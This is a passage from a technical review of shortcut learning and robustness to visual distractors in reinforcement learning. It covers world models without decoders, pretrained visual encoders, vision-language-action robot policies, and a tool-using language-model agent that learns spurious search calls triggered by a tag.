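where P gives the probabilities of the next situation and W is the distance between two such distributions, itself measured with d. A robot in the same pose in front of two different video frames earns the same rewards and moves the same way, so the distance is zero. If one pose earns 0.2 more than another under every action and both then lead to the same place, the distance is 0.2.

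Deep Bisimulation for Control, a method from 2021, trains an encoder so that distances between its outputs approximate this measure. The method can fail if the agent has not yet found any reward, because every difference in reward is then zero and an encoder that gives the same output for every image fits the data perfectly. The measure is also defined on the true task, but the agent has to estimate it from its own experience. On a memorized Sonic run, the clock and the character's position always change together, so the agent can't tell from the data that only one of them matters.

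### Predicting features instead of pixels

A decoder-free model has to make its latent state informative in some other way. Hafner and colleagues tried one in 2019. The image loss gives way to

ln q(s_t | o_t) − ln Σ q(s_t | o′),

where s_t is the latent state, o_t is the matching image and the sum runs over other images o′ in the batch. The score is high when the state fits its own image better than it fits the others. According to Li, this version did worse than pixel reconstruction on most tasks.

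Contrastive objectives require far less information than reconstructing an image, since picking the right image out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. But those bits may not describe the robot. If each episode has its own background video, the video alone may be enough to identify the image.

Li's 2026 contrastive model predicts the future instead of reconstructing pixels. Given the latent state and the next few actions, it has to identify the features of small patches of a later image among patches from other images. Li compared it with the original Dreamer and with "momentum prediction", in which the latent state predicts the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. All three did about equally well on three clean control tasks. With natural video behind the robot, the contrastive model clearly beat both others on every task, and momentum prediction performed close to random play. Li explains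 that the objective doesn't require the model to reproduce the background. This is only a partial explanation, because information about a continuously playing video also helps to predict later patches. The experiment was small, with three random seeds, and used an older version of Dreamer.

Several other methods replace the decoder:

- DreamerPro (2022) compares images and latent states with a set of learned reference vectors.
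- RePo (2023) relies on reward prediction and penalizes latent detail that the dynamics model can't foresee.
- *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) trains the memory h_t to predict a continuous representation of the next image.
- R2-Dreamer, by Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), aligns the latent state with the encoder's output for the current image, while discouraging features that duplicate one another.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares R2-Dreamer and another decoder-free model with DreamerV3, but cautions that the models differ in their auxiliary networks and loss scales as well as their objectives. The difference in scores therefore can't be attributed to the missing decoder alone.

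Researchers often train a separate decoder for a decoder-free model afterwards to see what its latent state contains. MuDreamer's decoded pictures show a clear body on a blurry background. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model that predicts features, produces similar pictures, but its developers attribute the blur partly to the added decoder's low capacity. A missing background in such a picture therefore doesn't prove that the features lack it.

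### Current results with moving backgrounds

Zhang and colleagues' StarWM keeps the decoder but restricts what reaches the latent dynamics. It divides the encoder's output into an 8 × 8 grid and learns four attention maps over it. The attended features enter the latent state, and everything else goes into a side channel that helps reconstruct the image but is not used in imagination.

Inverse dynamics and a contrastive task train the attention maps. Inverse dynamics favors whatever the agent's actions change, and the contrastive task favors content that stays similar from one frame to the next. The pixel loss still affects the features, but a gradient block keeps it from changing the maps. A variant, StarWM-R, also trains the maps to predict reward.

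The table gives averages of the published returns (out of 1,000) on six control tasks. Video replaced the background and floor during both training and testing. The video either played in order or showed a random frame from the same clip at each step.

| Method | Decoder? | Video in order | Random frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | Yes | 96 | 109 |
| Iso-Dream++ | Yes | 55 | 105 |
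| R2-Dreamer | No | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | Yes | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | Yes | 538 | 542 |

On clean backgrounds, DreamerV3 averaged 826 and StarWM 794. Even the best models lose about a third of the clean score when video covers the background.

Denoised MDP and Iso-Dream++ did worse than DreamerV3, which has no defense against distractors. This is a poor result for splitting the latent state, but it comes from Zhang and colleagues, who have a competing method. They used the recommended settings for each method without tuning them for these backgrounds, and each average comes from only three runs per task.

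R2-Dreamer, which needs no decoder, did best when the background video played in order. On Walker Walk, it scored 936 with ordered video, almost as much as DreamerV3 on a clean background (954), but only 158 with random frames. Zhang and colleagues think that its objective depends on a background that changes smoothly. However, R2-Dreamer trained for 3 million steps on ordered video and only 1 million on random frames, so it might have recovered some of the loss with longer training. Three R2-Dreamer runs of 3 million steps took 26 GPU-hours, against 104 for DreamerV3.

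The best evidence that the pixel loss itself causes harm comes from removing StarWM's gradient blocks. Without them, the return on Walker Walk with random frames fell from 873 to 181, and attention on Cheetah Run spread almost evenly over the whole grid, including the background. Removing the blocks also let gradients from the latent dynamics reach the attention maps. When only those gradients trained the maps and the pixel loss stayed blocked, attention was more focused, but the return was no better (135). Blocking the pixel loss is therefore not enough, and the attention also needs its own training signal.

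These tests measure whether a model can learn despite distractors that it sees throughout training, though MuDreamer's experiments also cover new backgrounds by using separate sets of videos for training and evaluation. Distractors that first appear at test time are a separate problem. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reports that objects rare in the training data often warp or disappear in a model's predicted future, typically by the fifth frame. An agent that uses those predictions is then planning for the wrong scene.

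### Reasons to keep the pixels

Reconstructing pixels gives a world model something to learn from at every step, but it also trains the model to represent irrelevant detail. Suppose a robot earns a point only when it lifts a cube. Until the first success, the model can predict reward perfectly by always outputting zero, so reward prediction does not train it to represent the cube. Reconstructing a 64 × 64 color image requires predicting 12,288 numbers at every step, and some of them show the cube. Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2019 that reward prediction should be enough given a large and varied dataset, but that learning from observations probably helps when data are limited and rewards are rare.

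*HarmonyDream* reports that a Dreamer agent that learns its model from reward alone is also inefficient. The paper's method automatically adjusts the weights of the image and reward losses during training so that neither dominates. This addresses the imbalance between 12,288 pixel values and one reward, but a heavier reward loss doesn't by itself stop the decoder from reconstructing the background.

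A detail may also become relevant later. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that face a series of tasks, such as easy CoinRun levels followed by levels with new enemies. Its world model still reconstructs pixels, but also learns which latent variables affect the reward and the dynamics. It keeps the irrelevant variables but doesn't pass them to the policy, and it reassesses them for each new task. Ha and Schmidhuber had already expected in 2018 that training the image model to predict reward could focus it on relevant areas, but that it would then have to be retrained for another task.

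Filters can discard things the agent needs even in a single task. In Ball-in-cup, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. StarWM's inverse-dynamics signal emphasizes the cup, which the agent controls directly, and gives little weight to the ball. With random frames, StarWM scored 98, and adding reward prediction (StarWM-R) raised the score to 303. DreamerV3 scored 965 on the clean version. On Reacher, whose target stands still, StarWM scored 391 with ordered video and StarWM-R scored 789. Reward prediction recovered much of the lost performance, but only because these tasks give enough reward to learn from.

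### Timers and scrolling clouds

The video backgrounds in these experiments are distractors, not spurious cues. A spurious cue such as the timer in Sonic covers few pixels, so it contributes little to the pixel loss, but it helps predict reward in a memorized level. Training a reward predictor or a critic can therefore lead the model to encode the timer, with or without a decoder.

A better reason to ignore the timer is that the agent can't control it. But this criterion fails for Sonic's clouds, because a network that predicts the action from two frames could use their scrolling. The criterion would also discard an enemy that moves on its own.

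Nobody seems to have trained StarWM, R2-Dreamer and DreamerV3 with a video that is correlated with the robot's progress. If the models that ignore random video learned to rely on the correlated video, this would show that their objectives filter out irrelevant detail but not spurious cues.

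## Do pretrained visual encoders make control policies robust to distractors?

If an encoder learns only from task images, its training images may all show the same scenery. A pretrained encoder has already learned from a large collection of other images, such as videos of people handling objects or ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled photographs. Researchers then train a small control network on the task to turn the encoder's output into actions. They either freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, or fine-tune it by continuing to train it on task data.

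### What a frozen encoder can remove

Photographs show similar objects in many settings, so an encoder pretrained on them may give similar output for a robot arm in front of any wall. Freezing the encoder also helps, because training on reward then doesn't change its weights and so can't make it better at recognizing particular training levels.

An encoder can help by shrinking a cue without removing it completely. In the two-number example, suppose it outputs the true signal as s and shrinks the cue to b·c·s, where c is +1 in training. If the control network's weights start at zero, gradient descent ends with the cue supplying b²/(1 + b²) of the action. This share is half for b = 1, a fifth for b = 0.5 and about 1% for b = 0.1. If c then changes to −1, the action for b = 0.1 is still 98% of the correct value.

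But pretraining uses no information about the control task, so it may weaken the features the policy needs and preserve the spurious cue. CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that learned to match 400 million images with their captions, probably represents digits well, since captions often repeat text in the picture. A control network on top of CLIP could still rely on the timer in Sonic.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

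Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, tested frozen encoders with behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. The tasks included moving simulated bodies, handling objects with a robotic hand, opening kitchen cabinets and navigating realistic 3D rooms. Outside the navigation task, the policies learned from only 25 to 100 demonstrations per task. Every pretrained encoder beat one trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. Early layers worked better for fine movements and later layers for navigation. Combining features from three layers worked about as well as using the simulator's exact positions and speeds.

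These results concern learning efficiency, not robustness, because the researchers added no distractors and did not change the scenes for testing. Their control network begins with batch normalization, which gives every feature a similar spread. If the encoder had shrunk a cue but kept it as a separate feature, this step would scale the cue back up to match the other features.

The from-scratch baseline was also weak. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan et al., 2022) repeated the comparison with the same demonstrations and added random image shifts to the from-scratch training. When a robotic hand had to turn a pen, the from-scratch success rate rose from 22% to 75%, and the best of three frozen encoders reached 81%. In a task that required moving an object to a target, the from-scratch rate rose from 17% to 51%, against 48% for the best frozen encoder. Pretrained encoders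 did slightly better with ten demonstrations, and training from scratch did better with 100. Freezing the encoder did save a lot of computation, because each image's features can be computed once and stored. An update on the robotic-hand tasks took 0.003 seconds instead of 0.263.

### New colors and moving backgrounds

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, make the best case that pretraining helps against distractors. Their method, PIE-G, freezes a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and uses the features from the second of its four blocks of layers. It trains the control network with DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ. They tested the agents on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, where agents train only on clean scenes. The table gives the published scores, averaged over five tasks for the color tests and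 six for the video tests. TLDA is an augmentation method that adapts its alterations to the task.

| Method | New colors | Video background | Video background and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 287 | 329 | 76 |
| SVEA | 755 | 748 | 408 |
| TLDA | 767 | 753 | 291 |
| PIE-G | 785 | 744 | 593 |

Pretraining added little with new colors or when video replaced only the background. It helped when video also covered the floor, where PIE-G's average was 45% above SVEA's. (Yuan and colleagues report 55%, which is the average of the gains on each task.)

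The table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because PIE-G also trains its critic on images blended with unrelated pictures, as SVEA does, and recomputes its batch-normalization statistics during testing. If a new background adds a constant amount to a feature, subtracting the feature's average over the test images removes that amount. This is useful, but it means the encoder partly adjusts to the test scenery.

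The comparison is cleaner on a robot-arm task, where the researchers left out the blending. PIE-G and DrQ-v2 scored about the same in training (199 and 204). After the colors of both the arm and the platform changed, PIE-G scored 44 and DrQ-v2 scored 0.8. The pretrained agent kept some of its skill but lost more than three-quarters of its score. The recomputed statistics may account for part of its advantage over DrQ-v2.

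The choice of layer had a large effect. On Walker Walk with new colors, an agent using features from the second block scored 884, and one using features from the last block scored 306. Methods with pretrained encoders also differed widely in their robustness to distractors. On Walker Walk with video over the background and floor, PIE-G scored 600, while RRL, an earlier method that also uses a pretrained ResNet, scored 46.

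Hansen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PIE-G, reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained policies by behavior cloning on clean scenes, then changed the colors or played video in the background. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores were:

| Training | New colors | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, recolored images | 53 | 33 |
| From scratch, blended images | 39 | 47 |
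| Best frozen encoder | 37 | 9 |

Only one of the three frozen encoders had been pretrained with random color changes, and it was the most robust. Recoloring images while training the control network on top of a frozen encoder did not help. Parisi and colleagues had found that pretraining with only cropped images worked best on average, and that pretraining with only recolored images did worse in all but one group of tasks. The pretraining that works best in an unchanged scene may therefore be a poor choice when colors change.

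### World models with pretrained encoders

The most negative result comes from *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider et al., 2024), which tested frozen encoders in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that use learned world models. Across ten tasks, agents with pretrained encoders learned no faster than agents trained from scratch, and usually did worse on unseen colors, sizes and object arrangements. Even encoders pretrained on images from the task itself did worse.

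The researchers suspect that pretrained features make reward hard to predict. In a pendulum task, models with larger errors in predicted reward tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.66). Scores correlated only weakly with errors in predicted dynamics (−0.22). These correlations don't establish the cause, and one encoder predicted reward well but still performed badly.

The test also favored training from scratch. In the control tasks, the agents trained on 80% of the available colors and sizes and were tested on the other 20%. An encoder trained from scratch could therefore learn that color doesn't matter, just as training on levels with both signs of c removes the shortcut in the two-number example.

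Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents after changing visual conditions that had stayed the same throughout training. They gave DreamerV3 either CLIP or DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images. In one task, a robot arm picked up objects, and the test replaced a light wooden table with a dark one. In the other, agents learned highway driving in bright, clear weather and were tested in fog, rain and darkness.

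Pretrained encoders did much better than encoders trained from scratch under the severe changes, although agents using them learned no faster. Frozen CLIP did clearly worse than the other encoders even in ordinary driving. CLIP supplied a single summary vector per image, which contains little information about where the other cars are.

The studies probably reached different conclusions mainly because they tested different kinds of change, but their setups also differed. In the 2024 experiments, DreamerV3's decoder reconstructed the encoder's features, while in the 2025 experiments it reconstructed the image. The 2025 study also used only three random seeds per encoder.

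### Which encoders hold up best?

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated manipulation tasks. They trained policies by behavior cloning, then changed the lighting or textures, or added one, three or nine unrelated objects.

Encoders designed for robots did well in the training scenes, but the best of them ranked seventh in robustness, behind several encoders trained on ordinary photographs. One robot encoder's success rate fell from 40% to 7%.

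Among vision transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how well the encoder's attention separated objects from their surroundings, a skill it had not been trained for. The Jaccard index measured this separation by dividing the area shared by the attention map and the true object outline by the total area they cover together. If the attention covers 200 pixels, the object covers 300 and they share 150, the index is 150/350, or about 0.43. Accuracy on ImageNet and a preference for shape over texture did not predict robustness among these transformers, though shape preference looked promising as a predictor for ResNets.

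An encoder that separates objects well will also separate a distracting object from the table, so the control network still has to learn which one matters. This may be easier to learn when each object has its own features. In the experiments, the transformers with the highest segmentation Jaccard index kept the highest success rates as the number of distracting objects grew. But the encoders also differed in their training data and augmentation, so the correlation doesn't show that better segmentation causes robustness.

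In a small test, a real robot picked up a screwdriver in four of ten attempts with a high-index encoder and in none with a robot encoder that had a similar network. The screwdriver's position and the lighting differed from training, but the test added no distractors.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 14 encoders in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* and found that the encoders' usefulness depended heavily on how the policy learned, so a ranking from behavior cloning may not hold for reinforcement learning. They also found that classification accuracy helped predict control performance. This is compatible with the ImageNet result above, because a feature can help a policy learn a task without helping it cope with a new scene.

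### Freezing, fine-tuning and attention pooling

When the encoder is frozen, its sensitivity to the background is fixed, and only the control network can learn how much background information to use. Fine-tuning on the task can change the encoder's sensitivity. If the background varies during training, the encoder can learn to ignore it. If the background never varies, training does not penalize sensitivity to it, and the encoder may lose some of the robustness it gained from pretraining on photographs. If the background is correlated with reward, fine-tuning can make the encoder more sensitive to it.

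The experiments broadly fit this account. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered PIE-G's score on Walker Walk from 600 to 455 when video covered the background and floor. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on robotic-hand demonstrations. In unchanged scenes, fine-tuning reduced all three success rates without random shifts but raised two of them with shifts, in one case from 64% to 81%.

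Jones and colleagues fine-tuned only the last quarter of the encoder's layers, at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the system. This gave the highest average performance under the most extreme changes. The encoders that lost less of their original training tended to generalize best, which suggests that partial fine-tuning helps by leaving the early layers intact.

Attention pooling leaves the encoder frozen and changes how its output reaches the control network. A vision transformer produces a list of features for each image patch, and these are often averaged over all patches. Attention pooling uses a weighted sum instead, and training adjusts the rule that sets the weights. If the relevant objects cover 10% of the patches and a new tablecloth changes the features of all the others by δ, the average changes by 0.9δ. With 95% of the weight on the relevant patches, the weighted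 sum changes by only 0.05δ, provided that the new pattern doesn't increase the weight on the other patches.

*The Temporal Trap* (2025) tested a pooling method of this kind, Attentive Feature Aggregation, by replacing the tabletop with one of 30 textures, some vividly patterned. The method improved robustness on every task, up to threefold on some. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of images benefited most. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) reports significant gains over standard pooling in simulation and on real robots, without additional augmentation or fine-tuning.

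Attention pooling could make a policy rely more on a spurious cue than average pooling would. With 256 patches, a clock that fills one patch contributes 0.4% of the average. If the clock predicts the right action in training, attention pooling can learn to give that patch most of the weight.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How the policy learned | Variety in training images | Change at test time | Pretrained compared with from scratch |
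|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | Imitation | Little | None | Better |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Blended images | Colors, video | Similar, but better when video covers the floor |
| Hansen and colleagues | Imitation | Recolored or blended images | Colors, video | Worse |
| Schneider and colleagues | World model | Many colors and sizes | Other colors and sizes | Usually worse |
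| Jones and colleagues | World model | Little | New table, fog, rain, darkness | Much better |

Pretrained encoders seem to help most when the test images differ from anything in the training images or augmentation. When training already includes similar changes, an encoder trained from scratch can learn to ignore them and fits the task better.

In one exception, policies that Hansen and colleagues trained from scratch on recolored images beat the best frozen encoder on video backgrounds, 33 to 9, although video backgrounds look little like recolored scenes. This may be because the simple simulated scenes look very different from the photographs used in pretraining, whereas realistic driving scenes are closer to them. Task family and kind of visual change vary together across these studies, so the results can't separate their effects. The most recent direct comparison with training from scratch,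 from 2025, used two older encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and newer ones may behave differently.

None of these studies tests a spurious cue. A quick first check would be to train a small classifier to predict Sonic's timer from a frozen encoder's features. If it succeeds, the control network can use the timer too, and freezing the encoder won't prevent the policy from relying on it.

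## Do robot policies and tool-using agents built on large models take the same shortcuts?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the left target". Researchers build one from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, by adding a part that outputs movements.

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations (behavior cloning), with no reward and usually no critic. They still have the same visual fault, because any cue that helps predict the demonstrator's movement reduces the training error, as in the two-number example.

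### Why imitation barely rewards reading the instruction

Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. *APT* (2026) starts from the inequality

0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. The middle expression is the most that reading the instruction can improve the prediction, and it can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction once the policy has seen the image. Suppose a dataset has two equally common instructions, and the scene gives away the right one in 99% of demonstrations. Reading the instruction then saves at most 0.08 bits. *APT* argues that training drifts toward the simpler policy that uses only vision. That last step doesn't follow from the inequality, and some models resist the shortcut.

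Benchmark scores can hide these shortcuts. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that officially released VLAs kept most of their success on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, when given no instructions. When given new instructions in familiar scenes, the robots often reached for the object from the training task. They did better when that object was removed.

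### Crossing the task and the cue

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, define a visual shortcut in terms of a task T and an irrelevant cue Z, such as the camera angle. T and Z are statistically dependent in training, so their mutual information I(T; Z) is above zero. For example, the training data might contain only the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B). The test then uses the swapped pairs (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A).

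The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. In the LIBERO experiments, an episode counts as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl when it first closes.

The shortcut rate separates shortcut-taking from general failure, which a falling score in an altered Atari game can't do. The robot has seen both tasks and both camera angles, and only the combination is new. The rate rises when the robot competently does the wrong task, but not when it fumbles. In the hardest LIBERO test, a small VLA called SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of crossed episodes, but its shortcut rate was 0%, so its failures didn't come from following the camera angle.

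### Datasets made of separate islands

Robot data tends to contain such correlations. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of over a million robot episodes, combines datasets from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025) found that most of its sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and that only 165 of 182,158 tasks appear in more than one. A policy can therefore infer the likely task from how the room looks. The researchers asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three instead reached for a Coke can, as in a task found only in another sub-dataset.

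Xing and colleagues model two sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. They measure the link between task and viewpoint by normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1 and here equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. But the viewpoint still reveals exactly one bit about the task, namely which sub-dataset it came from. Variety inside separate islands dilutes the correlation without breaking it.

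A second formula gives an upper limit on the link that falls as the sub-datasets overlap more, but its proof works only if shared items are equally common in both. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks, split 99 to 1 in one and 1 to 99 in the other, and each has four viewpoints that the other lacks. The formula gives a limit of 0.32, but the true value is 0.46. A nominal overlap may therefore do little to weaken the link.

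In LIBERO, Xing and colleagues varied the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, the distance between the two ranges, the number of object positions (one to five), and whether the positions of the two sub-datasets were intermingled or apart. More variety within sub-datasets and less distance between them reduced shortcuts, though more object positions did not help a policy without language input. With enough variety or a small enough distance, policies went from complete failure on crossed pairs to some success, and they stopped taking the shortcut before they learned the right behavior. The camera experiment can't fully separate variety from distance, because widening two ranges around fixed centers also brings their edges closer together.

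More variety can also hurt performance. Raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own reduced the success of MiniVLA, a small VLA, to zero on crossed pairs of task and viewpoint, because each new viewpoint also identified a task.

They then fine-tuned π0, a VLA already pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real arm. They recorded each of the two tasks with a different camera. People watched the test videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

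| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success on crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third task filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus computer-generated images from the other camera's angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third task is an interesting remedy because it leaves the shortcut intact for the first two, so a policy could still fit every demonstration while using the camera to choose between them. But each camera now goes with two instructions, so the policy has to use the instruction at least some of the time, and it apparently learned to use it in general. The published rates suggest about 20 trials per row, which is enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.75 but not 0.55 from 0.75. The experiment also lacks a control with the same number of extra demonstrations that don't connect the two cameras.

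### Scrubbing the task out of the visual features

New demonstrations are expensive, so Gerigk and colleagues changed the training procedure. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the current task from the visual features. The classifier learns normally, but its gradient reaches the visual layers with the sign reversed, which trains them to make the task harder to predict. The total loss is the imitation loss plus a weight w times the classifier's loss.

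The policies were trained on two LIBERO tasks filmed from widely separated angles. The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 (π0's successor) | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

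For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three runs, and the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. On a physical robot, where a cup's color and a towel in the background both revealed the task, one SmolVLA variant went from 0% to 100% success on crossed pairs. That result comes from a single training run.

Scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, since a new classifier trained afterward could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues think these features become unreliable because they keep shifting during training, while the instruction stays stable. Directly penalizing attention to the image was much less effective than scrubbing and left π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%, another sign that attention weights don't reliably show which inputs a network uses.

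The main weakness is how Gerigk and colleagues chose w. For each model, they used one run to pick the value that did best on the crossed pairs. A laboratory that doesn't know which cue its robot relies on has no crossed pairs to tune with, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing w from ordinary data is an unsolved problem. They also tested only two tasks at a time.

### Predicting features that ignore the viewpoint

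*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* presents a second remedy, DILL, which first trains two video encoders on altered clips. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different viewpoints, backgrounds or noise. The domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips under the same alteration. A loss discourages the two outputs from sharing information. The policy then learns by imitation while also predicting the task encoder's output for the next few frames. Another loss keeps the policy's representation of the present separate from the domain encoder's output.

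They tested it on ten LIBERO tasks, filming five only from the left and five only from the right in training, then swapping the sides for testing.

| Policy | Success on trained pairs | Success on swapped pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| With DILL's altered clips as extra data | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| With prediction of ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
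| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Altered clips alone barely improved performance on swapped pairs, so image augmentation doesn't explain the gain. Predicting the future doesn't explain it either, since the version without it resisted the shortcut just as well, though it did worse on the original pairs. On a real robot, predicting present task features worked as well on swapped pairs as predicting future ones (83.3% against 80.2%), while ordinary imitation reached 29.7%. The gain seems to require a target that doesn't depend on the viewpoint.

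DILL also held up better when lighting, background, camera and image noise changed in LIBERO-Plus, a robustness benchmark, averaging 69.1% success against 57.7% for the best outside baseline. But when the benchmark reworded the instructions, DILL succeeded 2.9% of the time and that baseline 70.5%, which suggests that DILL still depended on the exact sentences it saw in training.

### When the instruction is the shortcut

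The wording of an instruction can mislead a policy just as scenery can. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the red object was always the lower one in training. When the researchers moved it to the top, the word "red" could still make the policy move down. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that perform the operation usually paired with a familiar noun, even when the verb changes. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that an instruction can trigger a familiar movement, so strengthening the instruction's influence does not necessarily help the robot reach the object now in front of it.

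This limits what we can expect from task scrubbing, since it works by increasing the influence of the instruction. The crossed tests show that the policy follows the instruction rather than the camera angle, but they don't show that it connects the words to the right objects in an unfamiliar layout.

### Tool calls set off by a tag

Language-model agents can also be trained with reinforcement learning, and the cues they exploit can be text rather than visual. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer questions with a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from Python. The reward depended only on the final answer.

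The researchers added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index number, to every factual question. At test time they put the same tag on math problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. An agent can ignore a useless search and still answer correctly, so a reward for correct answers often doesn't penalize it.

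They used a different cue, an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, and varied the percentage of training questions containing it that were paired with search. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on math problems.

| Cue-bearing questions paired with search | DeepMath (harder problems) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
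| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and above and largely gone at 70% and below. Each row comes from one run of 30 training steps, so with more runs the sharp change between 70% and 80% could shift or become more gradual.

Code-like cues on the math problems produced no comparable habit of calling Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on math, so the agent never learned a rewarding use of Python to associate with the cue. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two tools. The cues' meaning also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

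The proposed remedy was to have a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, with a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary one. The cue's effect fell to 0.3 points or less, with no loss of accuracy on the math problems. This remedy depends on outside knowledge of what the task requires. The published results for this reward cover only math problems, which need almost no searching, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it should.

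### What scale and pretraining changed

Adding data has not removed shortcuts when the new data repeats the same pairings. Policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million episodes, still picked a task by the look of the room, a shortcut similar to the one involving the coin in CoinRun. Better pretraining data doesn't prevent narrow fine-tuning from introducing shortcuts either. Xing and colleagues praise π0.5 for its carefully varied training data, but its shortcut rate was 100% after Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks with matching camera angles.

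Larger or more capable models weren't less likely to take shortcuts. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, took none in the LIBERO tests. But it took many when Gerigk and colleagues replaced its vision-language model with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark scores of the models they tried.

Pretraining on robot movements did prevent the shortcut in one comparison. In a simulated block-placing task where the background color revealed the instruction, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, while the same network with an untrained action expert had a rate of 100%. But the pretrained version still succeeded in only 5% of crossed episodes before scrubbing.

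Pretraining may have contributed to the tool-using agent's shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, the web-index tag had almost no effect on how often the model searched. Thirty training steps were enough to teach it to search in response to cues, but mainly cues whose meaning already suggested searching. Unlike a game agent that starts from random weights, a language model already has associations with words, so predicting which cues it will pick up requires considering those associations.
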